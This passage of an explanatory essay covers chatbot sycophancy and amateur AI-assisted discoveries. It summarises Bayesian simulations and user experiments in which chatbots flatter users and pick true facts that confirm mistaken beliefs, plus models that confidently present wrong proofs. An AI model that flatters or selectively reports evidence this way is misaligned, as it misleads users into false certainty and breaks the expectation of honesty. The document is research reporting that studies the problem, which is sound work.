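Most chatbots are somewhere in between. If a bot is sycophantic half the time (π = 0.5) and the user has just spoken in favour of the theory, it will give a favourable report with probability 0.8 if the theory is right and 0.7 if it is wrong. A favourable report therefore multiplies the odds that the theory is right by only 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, and twelve in a row would justify odds of about 5 to 1. An unfavourable report keeps its full weight, because the bot can produce one only when it is picking at random.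 For a user who knows how sycophantic this bot is, one unfavourable report cancels about three favourable ones.

### Results of the simulations

The researchers varied π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each value. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% confident of the false belief. Such spirals were very rare with an honest bot (π = 0). They were significantly more common at π = 0.1, kept rising with π, and reached half of all conversations at π = 1. When π = 1, the bot's reports contain no information about the world, so what the user becomes certain of depends on the opinions they happen to voice early on. The half of users who end up certain of the truth have no better grounds for their belief than the half who spiral.

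To separate the effect of sycophancy from that of unreliability, the researchers also simulated a bot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. This bot also caused spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic bot at every value of π above 0. False reports do more harm when they match the user's opinion, because each one makes the user more likely to voice that opinion again in the next round.

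When the sycophantic bot could not lie, only choose between true facts, spirals became less common, but their rate was still significantly above the honest bot's from π = 0.1 upward.

Under the paper's likelihoods, a bot can mislead a user just by selecting which true facts to report. When the theory is wrong, each fact has a 40% chance of favouring it, so the bot's two facts both count against it only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. A fully sycophantic but truthful bot can therefore give a favourable report 64% of the time to a user who speaks in favour of the theory. With ten facts to choose from, it could do so more than 99% of the time. A real chatbot usually has far more than two relevant facts available, so the simulations may understate the effect of selection.

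A user who voices doubt gets an unfavourable report from this bot 84% of the time, so the conversation can also lead back to the truth. The reports tend to lower the user's confidence when it is below about 71% and raise it when it is above that level. A user who starts out 50% confident needs only three more favourable reports than unfavourable ones to pass 71%.

The researchers then simulated users who had been warned. These users knew exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its reports but not how often it does so (π), which they estimated from its replies. They fell into far fewer spirals than unwarned users, but still significantly more than with the honest bot for every π from 0.1 to 0.5. The rate fell from π = 0.6 upwards because a bot that agrees nearly every time is easy to recognise. When the sycophantic bot could report only true facts, warned users spiralled significantly more often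 than with the honest bot from π = 0.2 onwards, and this bot misled them more often than the one that could lie. The researchers suspect this is because carefully chosen facts look more like chance.

"Significantly" doesn't mean "greatly" here, because with 10,000 conversations at each setting, a test can detect a very small difference. The researchers describe some of the remaining increases as small. The simulations give good reason to warn users and to make chatbots more truthful, but they also show that neither measure fully solves the problem.

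### What the model leaves out

The researchers treat their ideal reasoners as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a sycophantic chatbot, which is only partly right. The unwarned simulated user reasons perfectly from the false premise that the bot picks its facts at random, and many real users know that it doesn't. A stubborn person who changes their mind less than Bayes' rule requires would also be safer than the simulated user.

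The model has a single yes-or-no question whose meaning never changes. Chronoarithmics kept changing, so evidence against one version did not necessarily count against the next. This difference probably makes the model underestimate how likely spirals are.

The model's lack of outside sources has the opposite effect. Suppose a user thinks the odds are 130 to 1 that a theory is right, then gets a test result that is 1,000 times more probable if the theory is wrong. The user's confidence should drop from 99% to about 11%. The simulated users never run such a test or talk to a friend. The model fits people who are isolated, or who, like Brooks, write to experts and hear nothing useful back.

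The model also leaves out emotion. Its users gain only information from agreement, but *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) found Reddit users who described depending on ChatGPT for constant emotional validation. Someone who enjoys being called a genius has a reason other than evidence to keep asking, and may be reluctant to conclude that the praise is worthless. Brooks kept going even after he came to suspect that ChatGPT was sycophantic.

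### Longer conversations

In the simulations, π stays the same from the first round to the last. A real chatbot's answers depend on everything in its context, so its sycophancy could rise or fall as the conversation continues.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each containing a claim that was false, contested or impossible to verify. When the models saw only the message, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Placing a technical conversation of roughly 24,000 words about mathematics, science and coding before the same messages lowered the average rate by 1.45 percentage points. Conversations of similar length that revealed a user's personality and circumstances raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they came from a different user.

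A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, raised the rate the most, by 7 points on average. All 14 models became more agreeable, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A long conversation between the profile and the message reduced the effect. Personal information, rather than length alone, therefore seems to make a chatbot more sycophantic, which is a reason to be careful with chatbots' memory features.

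The models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed less willing to hear disagreement. Without any added material, the rate was 34.2% for messages that signalled little willingness and 14.0% for those that signalled a lot. People who are becoming certain of a discovery probably sound less open to correction. If so, their certainty brings them more agreement, a second feedback loop that the Bayesian model does not include.

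These experiments are far from reproducing a delusional spiral. The team wrote the conversations in advance and collected a single reply to each message, so no model responded to its own earlier praise or to a user growing more excited. The Times's test with excerpts from Brooks's chat came closer, but the reporters used only one conversation and did not compare different lengths.

### Experiments on people

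In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) report the experiment closest to the Bayesian model. They adapted a classic psychological test in which people try to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. All 557 participants first saw 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another set from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". A set like 8-10-12 fits both rules, so it seems to confirm the guess without showing that it is too narrow.

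Participants were randomly assigned to one of five versions of the chatbot:

| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Give random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Give sets that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Be enthusiastic and validating | 11.8% | not given in the text |
| Give sets that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Run the game, with no instructions on choosing sets | 5.9% | +5.4 |

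The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm every guess. People who used it became slightly more confident, although very few had found the rule. The chatbot could produce this result just by choosing examples that fitted the guess, without saying anything false, much like the truthful sycophant in the simulations. Flattery may matter less than the choice of examples, since people with the enthusiastic chatbot found the rule at least as often as people with the ordinary one.

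A rise of 5.4 points on a 100-point scale is far from a delusion, and the task took about five minutes and didn't involve participants' hopes. The comparison with random sets was exploratory, and 16% of the people in that group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. Still, the gap in discovery rates is large and suggests that an ordinary chatbot can keep people from noticing that they are wrong.

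Bo and colleagues studied a more realistic task, in which novices have to rely on a chatbot for expertise they lack. They asked 24 undergraduates to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Every student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. Both chatbots received the same information about the student's misconceptions, but the highly sycophantic one had instructions to go along with them. Students achieved on average 49.3% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the less sycophantic chatbot, but only 4.8% with the highly sycophantic one, which was not significantly different from no improvement.

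The students also rated their confidence in 12 statements about each task before and after using the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot made them less confident in their wrong beliefs, while the sycophantic one left their confidence in those beliefs about the same. The experiment therefore shows sycophancy preventing a correction, but doesn't show it increasing certainty. One student who spent several turns on an irrelevant fix explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

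Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) noticed no difference related to sycophancy between the two chatbots, and on average the students rated them about equally helpful and reliable. Some blamed their own questions for the poor results. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the study was small, the two chatbots were deliberately different, and the results varied greatly between students. But the study shows why a general warning may not be enough. A warned user still has to recognise sycophancy in a subject they don't understand, whereas the simulated users knew exactly what to look for.

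The largest experiments concern personal conflicts, where there is no hidden rule to find. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those with the disapproving one. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

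The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot lowering people's confidence. Believing you were right in an argument with a friend is also very different from believing you have broken modern encryption. Batista and Griffiths describe an experiment by Rathje and others that comes closer to the grandiosity of a false discovery. After brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, participants held more extreme views, felt more certain of them, and rated themselves as more intelligent.

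Cheng and colleagues also tested whether it helps to know that the advice comes from a machine. They showed 801 people advice about an imagined conflict and attributed it to either a person or an AI system. People trusted the advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but sycophantic advice changed their judgement just as much. It had a stronger effect on those who saw the adviser as objective, which is how many people see a computer that appears to be checking their mathematics.

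In the live conversations, participants also rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality than the disapproving chatbot's, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The simulated conversations all stop after 100 rounds, but real users decide when to stop, and agreement seems to give them a reason to come back.

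## What counts as an amateur's genuine contribution

A chatbot that agrees with nearly everyone will also agree with the occasional user who has made a real discovery. Past discoveries by amateurs are a better guide than the chatbot's agreement to what kind of person makes one and how others can tell it is right.

A genuine contribution is a result that is correct, new and useful to other people working on the subject. An amateur's share in it is the part that would have been missing without them. Before chatbots, an amateur who sent in a correct proof had usually thought of it, so there was little need to judge their share separately from the result. Now an amateur can send in a correct and important proof after doing very little of the work.

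### Training, a post and contact with specialists

Some famous outsiders were trained in their field but lacked a research post. Albert Einstein was a patent clerk when he published special relativity in 1905, but he had studied physics at the Zurich polytechnic and was completing a doctorate, so he was not an amateur physicist.

Amateurs differ in how much training they have. Wouter van Doorn, one of the most active commenters on Bloom's website, works for a customer-support company and almost finished a master's degree in mathematics a decade earlier. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes an argument that he worked out without AI and posted in November 2025. Tao thought he had found a flaw in it, but after a rapid exchange van Doorn convinced him that it was right. Price has much less training. Quanta reports that he studied some mathematics in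 college and left before finishing, while Castelvecchi reports that he never went to university. Both may be true, since in Britain "college" often means a school for 16- to 18-year-olds.

An amateur can have contact with specialists without having any qualifications. Price had such contact, unlike Brooks. It is the easiest of the three to provide. Bloom added a comment function in August 2025, and by that autumn hobbyists were working on problems with professional mathematicians they had never met.

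### Kinds of contribution

Amateurs can contribute several kinds of thing, and some are much easier to check than others:

- **An observation.** Someone notices something and reports it, and other people can look in the same place.
- **A well-chosen problem.** Someone asks a question that turns out to lead somewhere. There is no quick check, because the question proves its worth only when other people work on it.
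- **A construction or counterexample.** Someone produces a specific object with a stated property, such as a shape or a set of points. A checker can test the object without knowing how the person found it.
- **A proof.** Someone gives an argument that a statement holds in every case. A checker has to follow all the steps, and one bad step can ruin it.
- **A theory.** Someone proposes a framework to explain many things at once. It has to account for what the existing theory already explains and then get something else right as well.

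Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) points out a further difficulty with mathematical theories. Unlike a proof, which is either right or wrong, a new theory succeeds only if other mathematicians keep finding uses for it.

### Five discoveries from before chatbots

In 1968 the mathematician Richard Kershner published a list of eight types of convex pentagon that can tile a flat surface, which he believed was complete. After Martin Gardner described the list in his Scientific American column in 1975, a reader found a pentagon that Kershner had missed. Marjorie Rice, a San Diego homemaker who had studied no mathematics beyond high school, read about this and began looking for more. She invented her own notation to track which sides and angles had to match. Gardner forwarded her first find to Doris Schattschneider, a mathematician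 who studied tilings. Schattschneider had to decipher the notation, but she could then check directly that the pentagons fitted together. By the end of 1977 Rice had found four new types. Proving that no others exist was far harder. Michaël Rao did it with a computer in 2017, and the final list has 15 types.

In November 2022, David Smith, a retired print technician in Yorkshire, was experimenting with shapes using free software and pieces of card. He found a 13-sided shape, now called the hat, that seemed to cover the plane without ever forming a repeating pattern. Mathematicians had been looking for a single tile like this for about half a century. Smith didn't claim to have a proof. He emailed Craig Kaplan, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who worked on tilings, and Kaplan's software laid out large patches of hats with no sign of repetition. Joseph Myers and Chaim Goodman-Strauss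 then helped prove the observation. The paper appeared in March 2023 with Smith as its first author.

In 2018 Aubrey de Grey, best known for his work on ageing, made progress on the problem of how many colours it takes to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians had known since about 1950 that the answer was at least four and at most seven. De Grey constructed a set of 1,581 points for which four colours are not enough, so the whole plane needs at least five. Other people could check the points with their own programs, and they confirmed the result within days.

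An anonymous user of the message board 4chan proved a theorem in 2011 while discussing an anime series. Fans wanted to know how many episodes they would have to watch to see all 14 in every possible order, if the orders could overlap. With three episodes, the sequence 123121321 contains all six orders in nine viewings. The user proved that for *n* episodes the sequence must have length at least

$$n! + (n-1)! + (n-2)! + n - 3.$$

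For three episodes this gives nine, so the sequence above is as short as possible. For 14 it gives 93,884,313,611. The proof attracted almost no attention from mathematicians until 2018, when the novelist Greg Egan found a new way to build short sequences and Robin Houston pointed out the old post. Houston and two colleagues rewrote the proof in standard form and listed "Anonymous 4chan Poster" as first author. Nobody knows whether the poster was an amateur.

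Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, volunteered for Galaxy Zoo, a website where the public helps astronomers sort images of galaxies. In 2007 she noticed a strange blue smudge beside one galaxy and asked on the forum what it was. The astronomers didn't know, so they observed it with other telescopes. It was an enormous cloud of glowing gas with too few stars inside to light it. Their leading explanation was that a quasar, a very bright galactic core, had lit up the gas and since faded. The object is now called Hanny's Voorwerp (*voorwerp* is Dutch for "object"), and van Arkel co-authored the paper about it.

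### Narrow claims and sweeping theories

All five claims were narrow, and a specialist could check each one without accepting the amateur's worldview. Someone with training also worked on each claim, usually adding a great deal. The 4chan proof shows that a correct, checkable argument can still go unread for years if no specialist happens to see it.

This pattern is easy to overrate. The five cases are well known because they succeeded, and plenty of other amateurs have sent narrow claims to receptive specialists and been wrong. A narrow claim is easy to check, which is a good reason to check it, but that does not make it likely to be true.

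Sweeping theories by amateurs have a much worse record, though there are exceptions. James Croll, who had little schooling, became the janitor of a Glasgow museum in 1859 and taught himself physics in its library. In 1864 he argued that slow changes in the Earth's orbit bring on ice ages, with snow amplifying the cooling by reflecting sunlight. Geologists took him seriously, and the Geological Survey of Scotland hired him in 1867. His dates for the last ice age were far too early, and the theory fell out of favour. The Serbian scientist Milutin Milankovitch later reworked the calculations, and in 1976 evidence from ocean-floor sediment supported the link between ice ages and the Earth's orbit.

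Croll's central idea was right, but it took more than a century to establish, and professionals had to correct much of the detail. He built it on existing physics and astronomers' published formulas for Earth's orbit, so critics could find specific mistakes in it. Chronoarithmics had no similar basis for critics to check. A comparable success from the past 50 years is hard to find.

Chatbots have not obviously changed this. François Charton, an AI engineer at the start-up AxiomMath, told Physics World in May 2026 that theory building was "completely out of reach right now" for AI. His remark may be out of date, since AI mathematics has advanced a great deal since then. But the best-documented AI-assisted successes by amateurs are still answers to questions that someone else posed.

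### Barreto and Price's earlier results

When Barreto and Price began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, they noticed that the model made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved. They learned to make the problem sound easier than it was, which Barreto called "gaslighting" the model.

On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers. He believed it was the first time a language model had solved an open Erdős problem by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said he had made it once before, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. His claim failed only because the result was not new, and unlike Brooks he had posted it where someone could correct him the same day.

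Their next result was new. Problem 728 concerns when one product of factorials divides another. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) gives the timeline. On 4 January Barreto announced a formal proof by Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. The proof was based on an informal argument from GPT-5.2 Pro. It settled one reading of the problem, but forum members weren't sure Erdős had intended that reading. Once they had agreed on an interpretation, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to cover it, and Aristotle produced the new proof on 6 January. Nobody has reported an earlier solution. The result is modest, though. Liu describes the problem as minor and within reach of known methods.

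### Benjamin Grayzel and Problem 659

Benjamin Grayzel is a borderline amateur. He had majored in mathematics and government, and was a master's student in computer science when he solved Problem 659. According to Dartmouth's *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem*, he wanted a problem that he could understand, that few people had worked on, and whose solution would probably be easy to verify. He traced the source of the one he chose to the back pages of a library book.

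The problem is whether *n* points can be arranged so that any four of them have at least three different distances between them, while the whole set has unusually few different distances. Only six four-point shapes have just two distances. Mathematicians had already proposed a suitable grid and ruled out five of these shapes in it. Gemini 3 Pro found that the grid also excludes the sixth, a regular pentagon with one corner missing.

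This missing step can be very short. In a regular pentagon, the ratio of the squared diagonal to the squared side is (3 + √5)/2, which is irrational. In a grid such as the points (*a*, *b*√2), where *a* and *b* are whole numbers, every squared distance is a whole number, so the ratio of any two is rational, and the vertices of a regular pentagon cannot all be grid points.

Grayzel worked through the parts of the solution he could follow, then took it to two Dartmouth professors, Peter Doyle and Peter Winkler. Winkler confirmed that it solved the problem. Tao and other reviewers later agreed that ruling out the last shape was new, but noted that Gemini may have drawn on earlier attempts. The contribution was real but small, and most of the solution existed before Grayzel or Gemini started.

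### Historical ciphers

In autumn 2026, people using general-purpose models decoded dozens of old secret messages. Carter Church, a 27-year-old engineer at a cybersecurity company, gave GPT-6 Astra an image of a coded letter that Napoleon had ordered sent to one of his generals in 1809. The model broke the cipher in six hours. Church told AFP that he had needed to know "very little" about code-breaking or the period (*‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, The Straits Times, 2026). He spent several evenings going over the result, then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it. Tomokiyo said in October that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

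These solutions resemble constructions, because anyone can apply the proposed key and see the result. Church told Live Science, in *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, that there was "essentially zero chance an incorrect key could produce coherent" and historically consistent text. That claim is reasonable for two dozen lines with a fixed key, but it fails for a very short message with a flexible rule. If every letter can have its own shift, one key turns a three-letter cipher into CAT and another turns the same cipher into DOG.

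In a post by the model-testing company Vals AI, someone who had spent months trying to get models to solve a cipher describes telling Claude Fable 5.1 to avoid ciphers that "could support many plausible answers". A less clear-cut case is a recent solution to an enciphered verse in *The Jewel*, a book from 1652. Readers commenting on the blog Schneier on Security questioned it because it was unclear whether the proposed rule reproduced the message from the printed text. Their comments are weak evidence that the solution is wrong, but checking whether the rule reproduces the message is the right test.

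### How many Erdős problems AI has helped with

Tao started a public wiki to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) counted its entries in September 2026. By then the wiki was no longer being updated, and its latest data were from 30 June.

| Category | Problems | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | No significant human involvement; no comparable earlier work found |
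| AI alongside literature | 24 | No significant human involvement; comparable earlier work found afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | No significant human involvement; comparable earlier work known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | Significant human involvement |
| Literature search | 77 | AI help in finding earlier work |
| Formalisation | 184 | Translation of a result into a formal language |
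| Rewriting | 9 | AI help with the write-up |
| Computation | 3 | AI help with calculations |

One problem can appear in several rows, so adding the rows together could count it more than once. The rows also include partial, incorrect and unverified results. None of the categories separates amateurs from professionals, so the table doesn't show how many amateurs have made a contribution.

It does show how often a result that looked new turned out not to be. Comparable work surfaced later for 24 of 81 problems, or about three in ten. The true share may be higher, since someone could still find earlier work on the 57 standalone problems. On Bloom's site, "open" means roughly that somebody looked for a published solution and did not find one. Liu notes, for example, that Problem 397 had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

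The wiki doesn't count failed attempts either. The Decoder, in *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, describes a database of attempts from early 2026 in which only 1% to 2% succeeded. In a larger trial at about the same time, Google DeepMind gave a version of Gemini 700 problems marked open. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites the trial's finding that only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions were "meaningfully correct". The trial yielded solutions to thirteen problems, but most of those solutions were already in the literature. Jiang and colleagues count five new solutions and Quanta counts four, so the number depends on how one classifies the results.

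Many of the problems that AI solved were also easy by research standards. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Bloom et al., 2026) explains that many were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques, although it names three important exceptions. Models have improved quickly since. In August 2026, the same team chose 68 open problems that seemed difficult and interesting. Epoch AI (2026), the research group that runs the benchmark, has since listed 17 of them as solved, with or without AI.

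### Whose insight it is

Van Doorn told Quanta that many of his recent papers "should be mostly credited to AI", because the ideas were not his. In *Solution to a Problem of Erdős Concerning Distances and Points*, Grayzel (2026) credits Gemini with the "core ideation" and says he verified every claim himself. If the model had the idea, the amateur's contribution must be choosing the problem, prompting the model, recognising a plausible answer or getting it checked.

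Choosing a problem can take real judgement. Winkler said that Grayzel "chose the problem wisely", and Grayzel's reasons support that. Barreto and Price started with random problems, which took much less judgement, and DeepMind's trial worked through 700 without anyone having to pick a promising one. However, people still seem to do most of the work of finding new questions. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, used a language model to read 32,944 mathematics preprints for statements about AI use. They found 1,225 papers whose authors disclosed that AI had helped to construct proofs, but only 146 that disclosed help with formulating problems. Authors may be less inclined to mention help with formulating problems, so the real gap could be smaller.

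Barreto and Price's experience suggests that prompting mattered with GPT-5.2, although they did not run a controlled comparison. Prompting probably matters less now. Church used one prompt and one image. OpenAI gave about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model in autumn 2026 and, according to Jiang and colleagues, used the same procedure for the vast majority of the results. The repeat runs on Problem 1196 also suggest that Price's model did not depend on a lucky prompt.

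Recognising a plausible answer is valuable because models rarely respond that they can't solve a problem. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helped to set research problems for AI in early 2026, told Scientific American, in *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, that a model will offer a solution 90 per cent of the time and "sound confident about it". Price gives each solution to a new chat, asks it to find mistakes, and repeats this until he has a solution that looks workable.

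Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of a model's proofs are right, and that this filter passes all of those and a tenth of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, 20 right and 98 wrong ones get through, so about one in six of the proofs an expert reads is correct, instead of one in 50. A fresh chat may well miss more errors, but even a mediocre filter saves experts a lot of time. Bloom told Quanta that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read, including the person posting them.

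Finding someone to check these answers was the step that most clearly made them contributions. Without the experts Barreto alerted, the proof of Problem 1196 would have remained unverified in Price's chat history.

None of this amounts to having the mathematical idea. One test of whether someone had the idea is whether they can take it further without the model. Rice used her method to find three more types of pentagon. Van Doorn says he works through a model's ideas until he can simplify and generalise them, which gives him a share in the final proof even if he did not start it. By contrast, when the forum settled on a different version of Problem 728, GPT-5.2 Pro adapted the argument.

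Sometimes no person has the idea at first, as happened with *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026). The authors realised that ChatGPT's proof had a gap only after Aristotle had finished a formal version. They had to translate that version back into ordinary mathematics to discover that Aristotle had repaired the gap. Until then, none of them had understood the only correct argument.

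ChatGPT deserves more credit than a telescope or Smith's software because it wrote the whole argument for Problem 1196. Smith's software drew shapes, and Smith himself noticed that one of them was odd. Price's role was closer to van Arkel's than to Rice's. Like her, he brought specialists something he could not explain that turned out to matter, and he became a co-author. The comparison is a little generous to Price, since van Arkel spotted the object herself.

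Professionals have not settled the question for their own work either. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the argument over human and machine credit that followed OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. In early December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided who should receive its $1 million prize for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI reports in *Math* that the institute's president told the BBC the rules predate AI.

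Jiang and colleagues suggest recording who did what instead of labelling a result "human" or "AI". Their list includes who selected the problem, corrected its statement, searched for earlier work, wrote the explanation and accepted responsibility for the result. For Problem 659, Grayzel would be credited with most of these, and Gemini with the missing step.

Such a record would also help a specialist who receives an unsolicited proof, because a sender who didn't devise the argument may be unable to answer questions about it, even if it is correct. The record matters to the sender too. If ChatGPT had told Price that solving Problem 1196 made him one of the great mathematicians, that would have been as false as its compliments to Brooks, even though Price's proof was correct.

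## How scientists decide which outsiders to hear

Price's proof reached people who could judge it because Barreto knew whom to tell. Most outsiders have to interest specialists who have never heard of them and who often decide in a few minutes whether to read on. Philosophers have looked for a rule that could justify such decisions, and sociologists have studied how scientists make them.

### Demarcation and boundary-work

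In philosophy, the demarcation problem is the search for a criterion that separates science from everything else. Under the best-known proposal, Karl Popper's falsifiability, a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed instead to norms that scientists share, such as judging a claim by the same standards no matter who makes it. But critics found these features outside science, or found them missing from scientists' everyday work. In 1983 the philosopher Larry Laudan dismissed demarcation as a pseudo-problem.

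A criterion for science would not show whether a claim is true. Brooks's claim to have broken modern encryption was false even though it was falsifiable. The proof of Problem 1196 is mathematics, so no observation could refute it, but it is correct.

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn pointed out in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983) that people distinguish science from non-science every day, even though philosophers have not agreed on how to do so. Schools teach chemistry and not alchemy, and journal editors reject some manuscripts as unscientific. Gieryn proposed studying how scientists make this distinction. He defined boundary-work as their "attribution of selected characteristics to the institution of science" to set some other activity apart as non-science.

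Gieryn described three occasions for boundary-work. One is when scientists want to expand into territory that another profession holds. The physicist John Tyndall, who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian England, had two rivals, the Church and practical engineers. He presented science as useful and tied to observable facts when arguing against the Church, and as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when arguing against the engineers. Science has both sides and Tyndall emphasised whichever one suited the argument, so Gieryn doesn't accuse him of dishonesty.

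Scientists also do boundary-work to protect their autonomy. In 1982 the US government was restricting the circulation of research that might help the Soviet military. A National Academy of Sciences panel replied that university research was basic science, and that the important leaks came from other sources, such as equipment sales and espionage. But when the panel argued for supporting research, it stressed how much new technology depends on basic science.

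Expulsion, which Gieryn called monopolisation in his 1983 paper, is the occasion that matters most to amateurs. Scientists keep authority and resources for themselves by labelling a rival "pseudo", "deviant" or "amateur". Gieryn's example is phrenology, the theory that the bumps on a person's skull reveal their character. Its main advocate in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a scientist. The city's anatomists argued that only people with enough training could judge claims about the brain. Combe told his audiences to observe nature for themselves, and compared himself to Galileo and Newton, whose truths experts of their day had also denied. The anatomists won. Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science did not let him form a phrenological section.

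The anatomists had a lot to lose, including their professional standing and their peace with the Church. That helps explain why they wanted phrenology out, but it doesn't show whether skull bumps reveal character. Answering that question takes evidence like that of the philosopher William Hamilton. Combe held that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women. Hamilton investigated and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one.

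Expulsion can also be a mistake. For long periods, most physicists did not regard as respectable the study of the foundations of quantum theory, which concerns what the theory means rather than how to calculate with it. *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2016) notes that physics journals discounted or wrongly dismissed David Bohm's work in this area. The subject is now large and fashionable, and the historian David Kaiser argues that some of the early, partly excluded work proved valuable to quantum computing and cryptography.

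The concept of boundary-work helps describe how scientists exclude people, but it can't show whether they were right to do so in a particular case. Experts may have a motive to exclude someone, but that isn't evidence that the person is right. An outsider who compares himself to Galileo, as Combe did, mistakenly treats it as evidence.

### Why ten physicists ignored a paper

The sociologist Harry Collins has spent decades among the physicists who look for gravitational waves, ripples in space and time that accelerating masses produce. Their best-known instrument, LIGO, sends laser light down two long arms and compares the returning beams to detect the very slight changes in arm length that a passing wave causes.

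In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, Collins describes a paper he received in late 2010 from a physicist he calls John Clapham. Clapham argued that the effect LIGO was looking for could not occur in a vacuum, so the billion-dollar search was bound to fail. He worked in the physics department of an established university, and the journal Progress in Physics had published the paper. A gravitational-wave physicist told Collins, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," and said the text and equations were professionally done.

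The paper was fringe science, meaning work that looks like science but that the relevant specialists have decided not to engage with. To learn how they decide, Collins emailed the paper to a dozen gravitational-wave physicists and asked them to treat it as if a colleague had sent it. Ten replied, including five very senior figures and three leading theorists. Two had heard of the journal, one had heard of Clapham, and none had heard of the paper. None intended to study it further, and only two said they would ask anyone else's opinion.

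Collins combined their answers with his own knowledge of the field to produce eight reasons for setting the paper aside:

1. Their training had directed their attention elsewhere.
2. Something about the style seemed wrong.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this article or a similar one by him.
6. He had little record of scientific accomplishment.
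7. The journal kept publishing the same few authors, and the paper mostly cited Clapham himself and little-known journals.
8. It was a typical attack on relativity, and such attacks were past their sell-by date.

Collins gave the first reason himself. Most of the others concern Clapham, his journal or his prose. Only the last concerns his claims, and it would apply to any attack on relativity, however good the argument.

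That last reason has more behind it than it might seem to. Several physicists mentioned evidence, such as the many experiments showing that light travels at the same speed in every direction. A couple added that the effects Clapham described, if real, would have shown up in other experiments over the years. One senior theorist had kept considering papers of this kind until the mid-1990s. Another theorist said he could dismiss the paper on purely technical grounds, because it disagreed with calculations he had done years before. (Collins points out that those calculations rested on premises Clapham was challenging.)

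In Bayesian terms, a century of failed attacks on relativity gives a new one very low prior odds of being right. Signs about the author, such as being unknown or citing oneself often, are much weaker evidence. Most specialists have never heard of a new PhD student either, and Collins admits that his own article has about as many self-citations as Clapham's.

The physicists used these signs because they had too much to read. One had a folder of about 800 unopened papers that had looked good enough to download. They also knew that the method could fail. "I know about the risk in missing an unknown Einstein," one volunteered.

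In this case their decision turned out to be right. LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015 with its light paths still in a vacuum, which Clapham had said was impossible. But one case can't show how reliable the signs are. Collins did not send the physicists a sound paper by an equally obscure author, so nobody knows whether they would have ignored that too.

A good reputation can win attention for a strange claim. Joseph Weber started the field of gravitational-wave detection by announcing that he had found the waves with a fairly cheap device, a claim that other physicists eventually rejected. They twice took the trouble to refute later unorthodox papers of his that they would have ignored from anyone else. By 1996 his reputation no longer earned him this attention, and they ignored his next one.

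An outsider would find it hard to apply the eight reasons. Collins had studied this community for nearly 40 years, but he couldn't conclude anything from never having heard of the journal, because he didn't know which journals a physicist should know. A very experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and saw "no obvious red flags". Both men lacked what sociologists call tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by working among experts and that nobody has fully written down.

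### How arXiv filters submissions

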